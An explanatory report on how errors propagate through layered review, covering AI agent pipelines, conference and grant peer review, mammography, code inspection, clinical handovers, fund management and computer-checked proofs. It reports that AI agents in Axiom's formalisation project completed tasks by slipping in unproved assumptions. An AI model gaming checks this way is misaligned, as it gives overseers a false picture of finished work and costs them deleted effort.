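The protection depends on the model's assumption that helpers filter out errors, so that a summary of ten findings is no more likely to be wrong than a single finding. If each summary passed on every error beneath it, the chance of an error-free context with two levels would fall back to 13%. The model also treats any error at the top as a total failure, which He acknowledges is too harsh.

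The 54% figure is also rough. It is one author's estimate, and *C* measures how an agent uses search results rather than how it summarises a colleague's report. An agent loses nothing by ignoring an irrelevant search result. If real summaries kept a lone item 90% of the time, two levels would deliver 85% of what one agent does. The estimate for briefs depends mainly on two systems, because the number of briefs hardly varied in the others, and it counts a misunderstood brief as a complete loss.

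The result also depends on the formula for crowding. If an agent could summarise up to eight items without losing any, 64 findings could pass through two levels intact as long as the helpers understood their briefs, while one agent reading all 64 would lose some. In practice, He recommends the widest span at which summaries stay nearly complete.

A second level of agents can also gather more findings for the same money, because a single agent's token bill grows faster than the number of findings it reads. By He's estimate, two levels deliver more than a single agent once the task exceeds about 400 findings. In the logs of coding agents, only 7.8% of 7,244 sessions delegated any work, and none used more than one layer of helpers.

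### A pipeline where the last step was the weak one

Errors passed from one step to the next are not always the main reason the final answer is wrong. In *CoCoReviewBench*, Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline of AI models to process peer reviews of 3,900 machine-learning papers. One step split each review into single opinions, and another sorted the opinions by topic. Later steps grouped opinions on the same point and identified disputes between reviewers, or between a reviewer and the paper's authors. A model then decided who was right, using the summary written by the senior reviewer in charge of the paper.

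Doctoral students checked the results for 50 papers. Sorting was right for 85% of the reviews and grouping for 93%, weighted by length. The pipeline misjudged 31.4% of disputes between reviewers and authors when the sorting was right and 47.5% when it was wrong. But sorting errors affected only 11% of the text, and that text made up just 16% of the material the pipeline misjudged. Even if sorting errors caused the whole difference, perfect sorting would have lowered the final error rate only from 33.2% to 31.4%.

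Most of the problems arose in the final judgement. The senior reviewer's summary often didn't address the specific point in dispute, and verdicts on rejected papers were right only half the time. Mistakes also clustered by paper, with every verdict right for 48% of papers and every verdict wrong for 18%. Deng and colleagues attribute this partly to some papers being harder to judge. Giving the last step of such a pipeline better information would help more than further work on the earlier steps.

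### How often people step in

Companies usually limit how much their agents do on their own. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 developers, 86 of whom had systems in use or in pilot trials, and interviewed 20 teams. Among the deployed systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% for fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers had fixed the order of the work in advance. For example, one agent that prepares requests for insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage first, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks.

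Frequent checks limit how far an error can spread, but a person may check before the error is visible. In the coding runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, a check at step ten would often have come after the decisive error but before its first visible sign.

Among the systems whose developers said how output was checked, 74% used human reviewers and 52% used AI judges, and many used both. Every interviewed team that used an AI judge also used human reviewers. Experts checked the judge's low-confidence cases and a random sample of its confident ones. That sample can reveal confident mistakes, which workers in Garicano's model never pass to the level above.

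The survey drew heavily on the researchers' own networks and closed in October 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to how much checking companies do now. The interviews give a more lasting reason for relying on people. Coding teams can run tests within minutes, but the insurance team learns of a mistake only when it causes a financial loss or delays a patient's approval.

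## Expert review in science, medicine and business

Scientists, doctors and fund managers have combined their judgements for decades, and some of their institutions keep records that show how well this works. These experts can usually see the whole of what they are judging, so their errors come less from lost context than from noise, shared blind spots and the method of combining their verdicts. Hospital handovers are an exception, because a doctor starting a shift depends on what the previous one mentions.

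### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, sends each paper to at least three reviewers. An area chair reads their scores and comments and recommends a decision. In 2014 the conference's organisers had two separate committees review about a tenth of the papers. The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment, when submissions had grown more than fivefold. The table uses figures from Cortes and Lawrence's *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues' *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

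| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

A second committee would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. The committees still did better than chance, and growth does not seem to have made them less consistent.

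If every paper had one right verdict, each disagreement would mean that one committee was wrong. The 203 disagreements in 2021 would then represent 203 mistakes in 1,764 verdicts, an error rate of 11.5%. The true rate could be higher, because the experiment can't detect cases where both committees made the same mistake.

Many papers probably had no right verdict. Area chairs and senior area chairs answered questions about 99 of the 203 disagreements. In 48% of the answers, they called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Some disagreements arose because one committee found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. The organisers rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of flaws they considered fatal. On 24 papers, the two committees were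 each unanimous but reached opposite verdicts.

The duplicated papers also show what serial and parallel approval would do with real reviewers. A single committee accepted 23% of them on average. Requiring both committees to approve would have cut this to 11%, and requiring only one would have raised it to 34%. If the committees had decided at random, the figures would have been 5% and 40%. NeurIPS used parallel approval for these papers, except when it found a fatal flaw.

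### Noisy scores and wrong decisions

Cortes and Lawrence used the 2014 scores to estimate how much individual reviewers differ. They treated each score as a sum:

score = quality that all reviewers see + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of the paper

The three parts of the scores had variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After a correction for leniency, which removes the 0.24, about half of the remaining variation came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share.

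Averaging the scores of three independent reviewers should reduce personal opinion to a quarter of the variation in the average, and two committees' averages should then have a correlation of 0.75. The measured correlation was 0.55, so the model probably understates how much committees differ. In 2021 the correlation was about as low before discussion (0.575) as after it (0.586), so discussion within each committee seems to explain little of the gap.

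If each committee in 2021 had three reviewers per paper, a correlation of 0.575 between the committees' average scores implies a correlation of about 0.31 between two individual reviewers. Raising the correlation between committees to 0.8 would then take nine reviewers per paper on each committee.

Organisers can also estimate this noise without duplicating any work. *The Review Lottery* (2026) does so using ordinary review records from ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. When its simulated committees were set up like those in the 2021 experiment, they disagreed about as often as the real ones.

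Noise matters most when a decision depends on small differences. In 2021 the two committees chose 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers for special presentations, and only three papers were on both lists. The overall disagreement rate was 23%, but it falls to 16% if near misses, such as rejections that the area chair would have been willing to reverse, count as agreement.

Less noise would not necessarily mean better decisions. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. To look for errors that both committees might share, they compared scores with citations seven years later. The correlation was 0.05 among accepted papers, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 among the rejected papers they could trace. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. These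 correlations are weak evidence about reviewers' accuracy, because citations measure influence rather than soundness and accepted papers cover a narrow range of scores.

### Grant panels that agree with themselves

Discussion can increase agreement within a panel without making its scores more reliable. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, recruited 42 experienced reviewers for four mock US National Institutes of Health (NIH) review panels. The panels judged overlapping sets of the same 25 grant applications. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, discussion raised agreement within panels from 0.09 to 0.55, while agreement between panels fell from 0.23 to 0.10.

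For example, two panels started with the same average score of 3 for one application, on a scale from 1 (best) to 9. In the first panel, the three reviewers had settled on 4 when the chair remarked that this was a very good score for a proposal with such serious problems, and all three changed their scores to 5. The second panel stayed at 3. Only 12 applications reached discussion in more than one panel, so the fall in agreement between panels is uncertain. But it is a reason not to treat a panel's agreement after a meeting as several independent opinions.

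In a second study, *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues examined the scores and written critiques of 43 individual reviewers and found no agreement. UW–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* partly explains why. Each reviewer consistently converted the number of weaknesses into a score, but reviewers differed in how they did so. An aggregator who received only the scores could not correct for these differences.

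This result is weaker evidence about grant review in general than it seems, because all 25 applications had won funding on their first or second attempt, as Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) noted in *When zero may not be zero*. Reviewers agree less about proposals of similar quality, even if they are just as careful. If two reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.33 across all applications, and quality followed a bell curve, the correlation among the best fifth would be only about 0.10. In two sets of real reviews covering the full range of proposals, Erosheva and colleagues found a reliability above 0.6. For three reviewers' combined scores, that corresponds to a correlation of at least 0.33 between individual reviewers, similar to the figure for NeurIPS.

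Funders still have to choose among the best proposals, where reviewers agree least. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund weaker applications 81% to 82% of the time, but only 33% to 35% of the time for the top-scoring ones. Reviewers with more expertise did not agree more often. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) examined 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that the factors they tested, including reviewers' experience and expertise, had mostly small effects on disagreement. But *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement among reviewers of European Union research grants, even before they met.

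### AI joins the reviewers

In 2025, ICLR ran a randomised trial in which an AI agent commented on reviews while people still judged the papers. The agent posted feedback on more than 20,000 reviews, an hour after the reviewer submitted each one (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025). It looked for vague comments, possible misunderstandings of the paper and an unprofessional tone (*What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?*, 2026). Reviewers could ignore the feedback, and about 27% of those who received it revised their reviews. More specific reviews should be easier for an area chair to combine, but they do not guarantee a better decision.

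In 2026, AAAI, a general AI conference, gave each of 22,977 papers a clearly labelled AI review. An AI system produced all of the reviews in less than a day. In a survey reported in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), authors and committee members preferred the AI reviews to human ones for technical accuracy and research suggestions. On a test built to measure how well reviewers find scientific weaknesses, the system found many more than a simpler AI reviewer did.

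A survey can't show whether the conference accepted better papers. Using one AI system for every paper also makes errors more consistent. Human reviewers' mistakes vary, so an author whom one committee treats unfairly may do better with the next. If an AI system undervalues a certain kind of research, it will do so for every such paper, and conferences that use the same system will repeat the mistake. Cortes and Lawrence had argued similarly that if human committees can't avoid errors, inconsistent ones may be preferable.

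### Two readers for each mammogram

Mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, are a better test of redundancy because most mistakes eventually become visible. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that in Germany and many other countries, two radiologists read each screening image independently, and a consensus meeting or arbitration may follow. This is roughly parallel approval, in which either radiologist can raise a suspicion, followed by a stricter step before anyone calls the woman back.

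Double reading still misses many cancers. The German programme detected about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier images of 119 Swiss cases of interval cancer, which is cancer that appears between a clear screening result and the next appointment. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 31% of them.

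More readers can help only with those visible cases. In a programme that finds 70 of every 100 cancers, if 31% of the other 30 were visible, perfect reading would raise the total to about 79. That figure may be too high, because radiologists who know that a woman developed cancer may see signs that nobody could reasonably have acted on at the time.

Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether AI could replace some of the second readings. It randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to standard double reading or reading with AI support. The software gave each image a risk score and advised the radiologists who read it. One radiologist read the images with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores.

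| | Double reading | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Women without cancer who got a clear result | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% less reading in the AI group, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper. The 12% fall in interval cancers was not statistically significant, but the trial mainly aimed to show that AI support was no worse. An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women found a smaller gain in detection, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes as just short of significance. In that analysis, the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

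Most of the rise in the share of cancers found came from the 1.4 additional detections per 1,000 women, since interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the additional cancers might have been found at the next screening without any harm from the delay, or might never have caused symptoms. According to the position paper, the benefit is probably real because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up should make this clearer.

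The trial shows that an organisation can do better by concentrating its second readings on the riskiest cases. It doesn't show that second readers are unnecessary, because it removed some of them and gave the rest new advice at the same time. It also kept a person looking at every image, unlike the fact-checking scheme that automated the AI's confident answers.

AI can also serve as an additional reader with different blind spots. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, the radiologists could not see the AI's results, but a high AI score sent an image to the consensus meeting even when both radiologists had considered it normal. Two radiologists plus AI did better than two radiologists alone.

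### More reviewers on the same code

Software developers also read each other's work to find defects. If each reviewer independently found 40% of the defects, two would find 64%, three 78% and four 87%. The gain from adding reviewers is smaller if some defects are hard for everyone to find. If each reviewer finds 70% of one half of the defects and 10% of the other, the overall rate is still 40%, but two reviewers find 55%, three 62% and four 67%.

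Adam Porter, Harvey Siy and colleagues tested team size in an experiment published in 1997. Professional developers inspected code for a commercial product in randomly assigned teams of one, two or four. Teams of four did not find significantly more defects than teams of two. Having a second team inspect the same code didn't significantly help either, and it caused long delays if the code's author had to fix the defects found by the first team before the second team began. In a later analysis of the same inspections, differences between reviewers and between pieces of code mattered more than how the teams were organised. The experiment involved only 11 reviewers on one project, so it could have missed a modest benefit from larger teams.

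### What doctors leave out of a handover

A patient's new doctor may make a mistake because the previous one forgot to mention something. *Evaluating the Quality of Patient Handoff Communication in the Department of Medicine* describes an audit at a Sudanese hospital. Before training, staff said how ill the patient was in 22% of 37 handovers and gave a summary in 11%. In the next round of the audit, they said how ill the patient was in more than two-thirds of handovers.

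The audit used I-PASS, a handover format with five parts. The outgoing doctor gives the illness severity, a patient summary, a list of actions and a plan for what might go wrong. The incoming doctor then repeats the main points, which can expose a misunderstanding. The format helps the outgoing doctor remember what to include, but an unusual fact can still go unmentioned if that doctor didn't think it was important.

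In 2014 Amy Starmer and colleagues published a study of I-PASS in nine North American training programmes for hospital doctors. They compared admissions from before and after the programmes introduced it, 10,740 in total.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | −23% |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 | −30% |
| Harm that was not preventable | 3.0 | 2.8 | Not significant |

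This is one fewer error for about every 18 admissions. But the study had no control group, so other improvements during the same period could have contributed. Doctors received training and feedback along with the new format, and they may have been more careful because they knew about the study. The small change in unpreventable harm is reassuring, because healthier patients or less thorough record-keeping would probably have lowered it too.

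Later studies support the effect on communication more clearly than the effect on patients. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 written handovers. Eight of nine quality measures were still better after 18 months, but readmissions and complications did not change significantly. These outcomes have many causes, so a study of this size could easily miss a real benefit.

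Getting staff to follow the format is a common problem, but a required form is harder to skip than a memorized list. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* cites a 2016 study in which a structured electronic form raised compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors.

### Mutual funds as a test of approval rules

Companies rarely record the good proposals they turn down, which makes Sah and Stiglitz's predictions about serial and parallel approval hard to test. Mutual funds are an exception, because their reports show which shares they bought and market prices show how the shares they didn't buy performed. *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) analysed 153,457 purchases by 609 US funds between late 2004 and early 2007. The study used analysts' descriptions to determine whether each fund had one manager, several who could each buy shares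 alone, or several who had to agree.

Csaszar compared each fund with 100,000 random selections of the same number of shares from those it had recently held. The scores below are in standard deviations, and a positive score means more error than chance.

| Structure | Funds | Shares bought per quarter | Missed gains | Bad purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any manager can buy | 52 | 26.1 | −0.28 | +0.28 |
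| One manager | 324 | 15.3 | −0.17 | +0.15 |
| All managers must agree | 233 | 15.9 | −0.12 | +0.10 |

As the theory predicts, funds whose managers could each buy alone bought more shares, missed fewer gains and made more bad purchases than funds that required agreement. Funds with one manager fell between the two on both kinds of error, although their differences from the funds that required agreement were not statistically significant.

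Total error was almost the same for all three structures. Approval rules can improve accuracy by making better use of reviewers' ability to tell good proposals from bad, but they cannot help if reviewers accept both equally often. In the stock market, reviewers have almost no such ability. The funds therefore show that structure changes the mix of mistakes, but they are poorly suited to testing whether it can also improve accuracy.

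Csaszar compared selections of the same size, so the result can't come only from some funds buying more shares. Funds whose managers could act alone must also have chosen shares with larger gains and losses. Teams that had to agree may have avoided shares that divided opinion, or bolder managers may have preferred to work alone. Nobody assigned the structures at random, and the structures explained only about 1% of the variation in errors. They also made no significant difference to errors in selling, which managers told Csaszar was often semi-automatic.

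Institutional Investor's *Mutual Fund Teams That Are More Democratic Outperform Their Autocratic Peers* reports on research that found higher returns for funds with more equal teams than for funds with hierarchical ones. Whether a team is equal or hierarchical is a separate question from how many managers must approve a purchase.

Even skilled reviewers can reject most good proposals when each proposal needs many approvals. Csaszar mentions that Procter & Gamble often reviewed new product proposals more than 40 times before they reached the chief executive. If each of 40 independent reviews passed 95% of good proposals, only 13% would pass all of them.

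### Why some settings learn faster

The studies used different measures, so their results can't be used to rank the professions by accuracy. But differences in the settings these professions work in affect how well each can correct its mistakes.

| Setting | When mistakes come to light | What reviewers have in common | How they pass on their work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and grants | After years, or never | Training and ideas about good research | Scores and free-form comments |
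| Mammograms | Often within two years | Training and the same image | Standard readings, then a meeting if needed |
| Patient handovers | Often within hours or days | Training, but not the same knowledge of the patient | A fixed list, or whatever the doctor mentions |
| Code | When a test or a user exposes them | The same code and often the same habits | Comments on particular lines |
| Mutual funds | Within months, mixed with luck | Public information about companies | A decision to buy or not |

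A screening programme can estimate how often its readers miss cancers or raise false alarms by following the women it screens. It can then use those rates to decide how many readers must be suspicious before it calls a woman back. A conference has no comparable record of which papers it should have accepted, so it can measure how often its reviewers disagree, but not the error rates it would need to choose the best rule for accepting papers.

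Shared training limits what a second reader can add in all of these settings. ScreenTrustCAD suggests that a different kind of reader can help where another radiologist might not. A structured handover such as I-PASS can supply facts that a doctor lacked, but reviewers with the same information can still disagree. NIH reviewers who had read the same application and used the same form disagreed about what a score meant.

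Fast feedback is useful only if it reflects the quality of the decision. Fund managers can see every day how their shares are doing, but luck affects prices so much that they could follow a poor approval rule for years without noticing.

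## Cases from mathematics: proofs too large for one reader

Some mathematical proofs are so long that their readers have had to trust parts they never checked. Proofs are a severe test of divided review because an error in any essential step invalidates the whole proof. They are also easy to learn from, because mathematicians can usually agree on whether a step is wrong, and later work often settles whether the theorem is true despite the error.

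### A theorem by a hundred authors

A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. Finite groups break down into "simple" ones, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification of finite simple groups lists them all, in 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

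Journal referees checked the proof of the classification of finite simple groups one article at a time. In 1983 Daniel Gorenstein, who had drawn up the plan for the proof, announced that it was complete. But one large part, on "quasithin" groups, depended on a long manuscript by Geoffrey Mason that had gaps and was never published. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith completed that part in 2004 with a 1,221-page proof. This was a failure of coordination, because Gorenstein had counted the quasithin part as finished when it wasn't, and referees of the other articles had no reason to notice.

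Finished pieces had mistakes too. Thompson (1974), in *Nonsolvable Finite Groups All of Whose Local Subgroups Are Solvable, VI*, reported that he had missed a simple group in earlier work and added it to his theorem's list. In the 1960s, two mathematicians miscalculated a number associated with one of the 26 exceptions, giving it first as 3 and then as 6, when the right value is 12. Because of the wrong value, others left a case out of the classification, a gap that Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon filled in 2008.

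Solomon, who studied the proof throughout his career, told Scientific American in 2015 that he didn't know whether anyone had read all of it. *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas 2015) describes a small group that was by then partway through rewriting it. A proof with fewer authors has fewer places where one person's definitions have to match another's.

### Referees who could not finish

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal-sized balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The proof had about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, assigned 12 referees to review it.

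The referees ran a seminar on the proof and checked many of its claims, some of which took weeks to check. Every claim they checked was right. After about four years they gave up, exhausted, without having certified the whole proof. The head of the panel said he was 99% certain that it was correct, and the journal published it in 2005.

Spot checks reveal more about how careful an author is than about whether a proof is complete. Suppose the referees check a random half of the steps. If the proof has ten flaws, they will almost certainly find at least one, but if it has only one, they will miss it half the time. If they initially thought there was a 20% chance of a single flaw, a clean check would lower that only to 11%. Someone who writes an obfuscated argument exploits the same weakness deliberately.

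Hales responded by starting Flyspeck, a project to have computers check the whole proof. People write the definitions, statements and proof steps in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant checks that each step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes how the widely used proof assistant of the same name relies on a small trusted core, or kernel, to check proofs from untrusted sources. If the kernel works, its check is reliable no matter who wrote the proof or how.

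Hales and 21 collaborators finished a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture in 2014. They divided the work into the written argument, a catalogue of possible arrangements and about 23,000 inequalities, which took computers around 5,000 processor-hours to check. One proof assistant checked the catalogue and another used the result as an assumption, so people still had to check that the two statements matched. During the project, Hales and colleagues published a list of errors in the original proof, but the theorem held, which showed a decade later that the referees' confidence had been justified.

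### Twenty-two million small questions

Contributors to the Equational Theories Project used a proof assistant from the start. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, launched the project in 2024 to study 4,694 simple algebraic laws. For each ordered pair of laws, contributors asked whether every operation that obeys the first must also obey the second. There were 4,694 × 4,693, or about 22 million, such questions.

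An operation can be non-associative even if the order of its two inputs makes no difference. Averaging two numbers is an example. Order doesn't affect the average, but averaging 0 with 0 and then averaging the result with 4 gives 2, while averaging 0 with the average of 0 and 4 gives 1.

Anyone could contribute to the project, including amateurs, and many contributors wrote programs that settled thousands of questions at once. The project counted an answer only after Lean had checked it. Contributors settled all 22 million questions, and Lean's website dates the project's completion to December 2025.

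Without this rule, 99.99% accuracy would still have left about 2,200 wrong answers. The errors would also have spread, because contributors derived most answers from other answers. If law A implies law B and B implies C, then A implies C, so one false implication can lead to many more.

Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, compares a mathematician on such a project to a program manager who designs the structure while people around the world "fill the holes", according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). The Equational Theories Project was easy to manage this way because its question was already divided. Like the million-move Towers of Hanoi run, it shows that weak or unknown contributors can do reliable work on well-defined pieces, but it offers little guidance on finding such pieces in a messier problem.

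### Agents that proved the wrong thing

Someone had to divide the classification into parts. In October 2026, the AI company Axiom completed a computer-checked version of the proof. Over 24 days, its staff directed dozens of AI agents that wrote about 43 million lines of Lean code.

Synced's *Dozens of Agents Take On a Giant Mathematical Project in 24 Days* (2026) describes a project in which staff drew up a plan with 108 milestones and about 380 tasks. Agents claimed the tasks from a shared list, and an agent that needed an unproved result could pass it to another agent.

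Some agents soon began finishing tasks by adding assumptions. Synced compares this to proving that a bridge can carry heavy lorries by assuming that its piers are strong enough. Lean accepted these proofs because the conclusions did follow from the assumptions. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines of code built on those assumptions.

A human reader could easily have missed an extra assumption in one piece and treated the whole theorem as proved. Lean prevents this, because no later proof can use the piece without proving the assumption or stating it as an assumption of its own. The mistakes therefore slowed Axiom down but did not make the final theorem less reliable.

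On 13 October, the agents were still producing plenty of code but completed only one milestone task. The remaining tasks contained so many unsolved problems that the agents couldn't tell how close they were to finishing. Axiom divided the tasks further and required agents to explain how the smaller results would combine into the result Axiom needed. Stating what the combined result had to achieve helped, as it had for the software teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied.

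### What the old proof had got wrong

Axiom found many minor errors and 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record that it had to resolve. The most substantial deviation concerned the unbalanced group theorem, which the classification relies on. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) explains that the theorem is true but that its 1986 proof relied on the false claim that a certain operation on one family of groups always led back to the same family. Axiom's agents found counterexamples to this claim. Axiom consulted two experts on the original classification, Solomon and Richard Lyons, and proved the theorem another way.

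The 2004 repair of the quasithin case also contained a mistake. One of its lemmas (minor results used to prove a larger one) stated that two quantities are equal, and an agent found a case where they aren't. Weakening the lemma to an inequality was easy, but later steps relied on the equality, so the team had to extend an earlier argument to cover the affected cases.

Readers tend to correct small slips in their heads without recording them. An earlier project at Tsinghua University in Beijing, *FormaTheoria*, checked four major theorems on the way to the classification. It had to reconcile conflicting definitions in two classic sources, according to Han's *AI Writes Nearly a Million Lines of Code* (2026). The longest chain of dependent results had 458 levels. If each level had a 1% chance of error, such a chain would be sound only about 1% of the time.

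Yet the classification was true. If each of the 34 deviations had independently had a 10% chance of making the theorem false, the theorem would have had only a 3% chance of being true. The typical risk per deviation was therefore probably below 10%, although this is only one theorem and some of the deviations may have been easy to fix. Mathematicians usually try to prove a statement only when examples and related results already suggest that it is true, so a broken step can often be replaced. The arithmetic for a chain of steps gives the chance that a written argument has no errors, which can be far lower than the chance that its conclusion is right.

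### Hundreds of manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that solve or make progress on 372 mathematical problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that an unreleased model produced them after receiving about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Checking the results by hand would take far longer.

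OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements, according to JRJ's *OpenAI Withdraws Three Mathematics Papers over a Sign Error* (2026).

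About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did (Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026, a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics). OpenAI had warned that results without Lean code might contain errors (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026).

OpenAI put the manuscripts in a public repository with a procedure for revising them. Readers choose what to check, so some manuscripts are likely to go unchecked. If people read manuscripts at random, with an average of three readers each, about 36 of the 722 would have no reader. Famous problems probably attract most of the attention, which would leave more of the others unread. Some mathematicians may also refuse to help. JRJ reports that one independent group urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI, saying that mathematicians had not asked for this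 work.

Papers written by people also contain mistakes that referees missed. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all of them. This result can't be compared directly with OpenAI's three withdrawals, because some mistakes in published papers are minor and readers had only a day to find the mistakes that led OpenAI to withdraw manuscripts.

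### Reading the statement instead of the proof

Even for the manuscripts with Lean code, someone has to check what the code proves. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always covered the main result, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily assume that it did.

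A formal statement can also differ subtly from what its author meant. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is at least 3. Xena gives a Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept this version as a well-formed statement, though nobody could prove it.

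Formal checking thus greatly reduces how much people have to read. They need to check only the final statement and the definitions it depends on. They don't need to check the proof's steps, or even whether its lemmas say what the author intended, because Lean verifies that each lemma is used exactly as stated.

Those definitions take up about 5,600 lines for the classification. If each line had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake that matters, there would be a 43% chance of at least one such mistake. At the same error rate, reading all 43 million lines would leave about 4,300 mistakes. In November, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups.

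Xena argues that the best evidence for the definitions is that Axiom proved the theorem with them. If a wrong definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would have been false and Axiom could not have proved it. But a definition that was too broad would add groups that don't belong on the list and make the theorem easier to prove, so the proof is not good evidence against that mistake.

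One safeguard is to have someone other than the prover write the theorem's statement. In July 2026, a project listed on Reservoir, a directory of Lean software, submitted a proof of an important part of the classification to a public benchmark, which re-checked the proof against the benchmark's own statement of the theorem. This keeps the prover from making the task easier by changing the theorem, although the benchmark's statement could still be wrong.

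The checking software can fail too, and Lean has had at least one bug that affected its reliability. The software can also be hard to run. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Xena's author ran out of memory trying to check it and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores.

Few questions outside mathematics and software can be checked in this way. Lean could verify that a bridge is safe if its piers are strong enough, just as it accepted the proofs with added assumptions. Axiom's agents could then prove those assumptions because they were also mathematical statements, but someone has to inspect a bridge's piers, and that person may be wrong.
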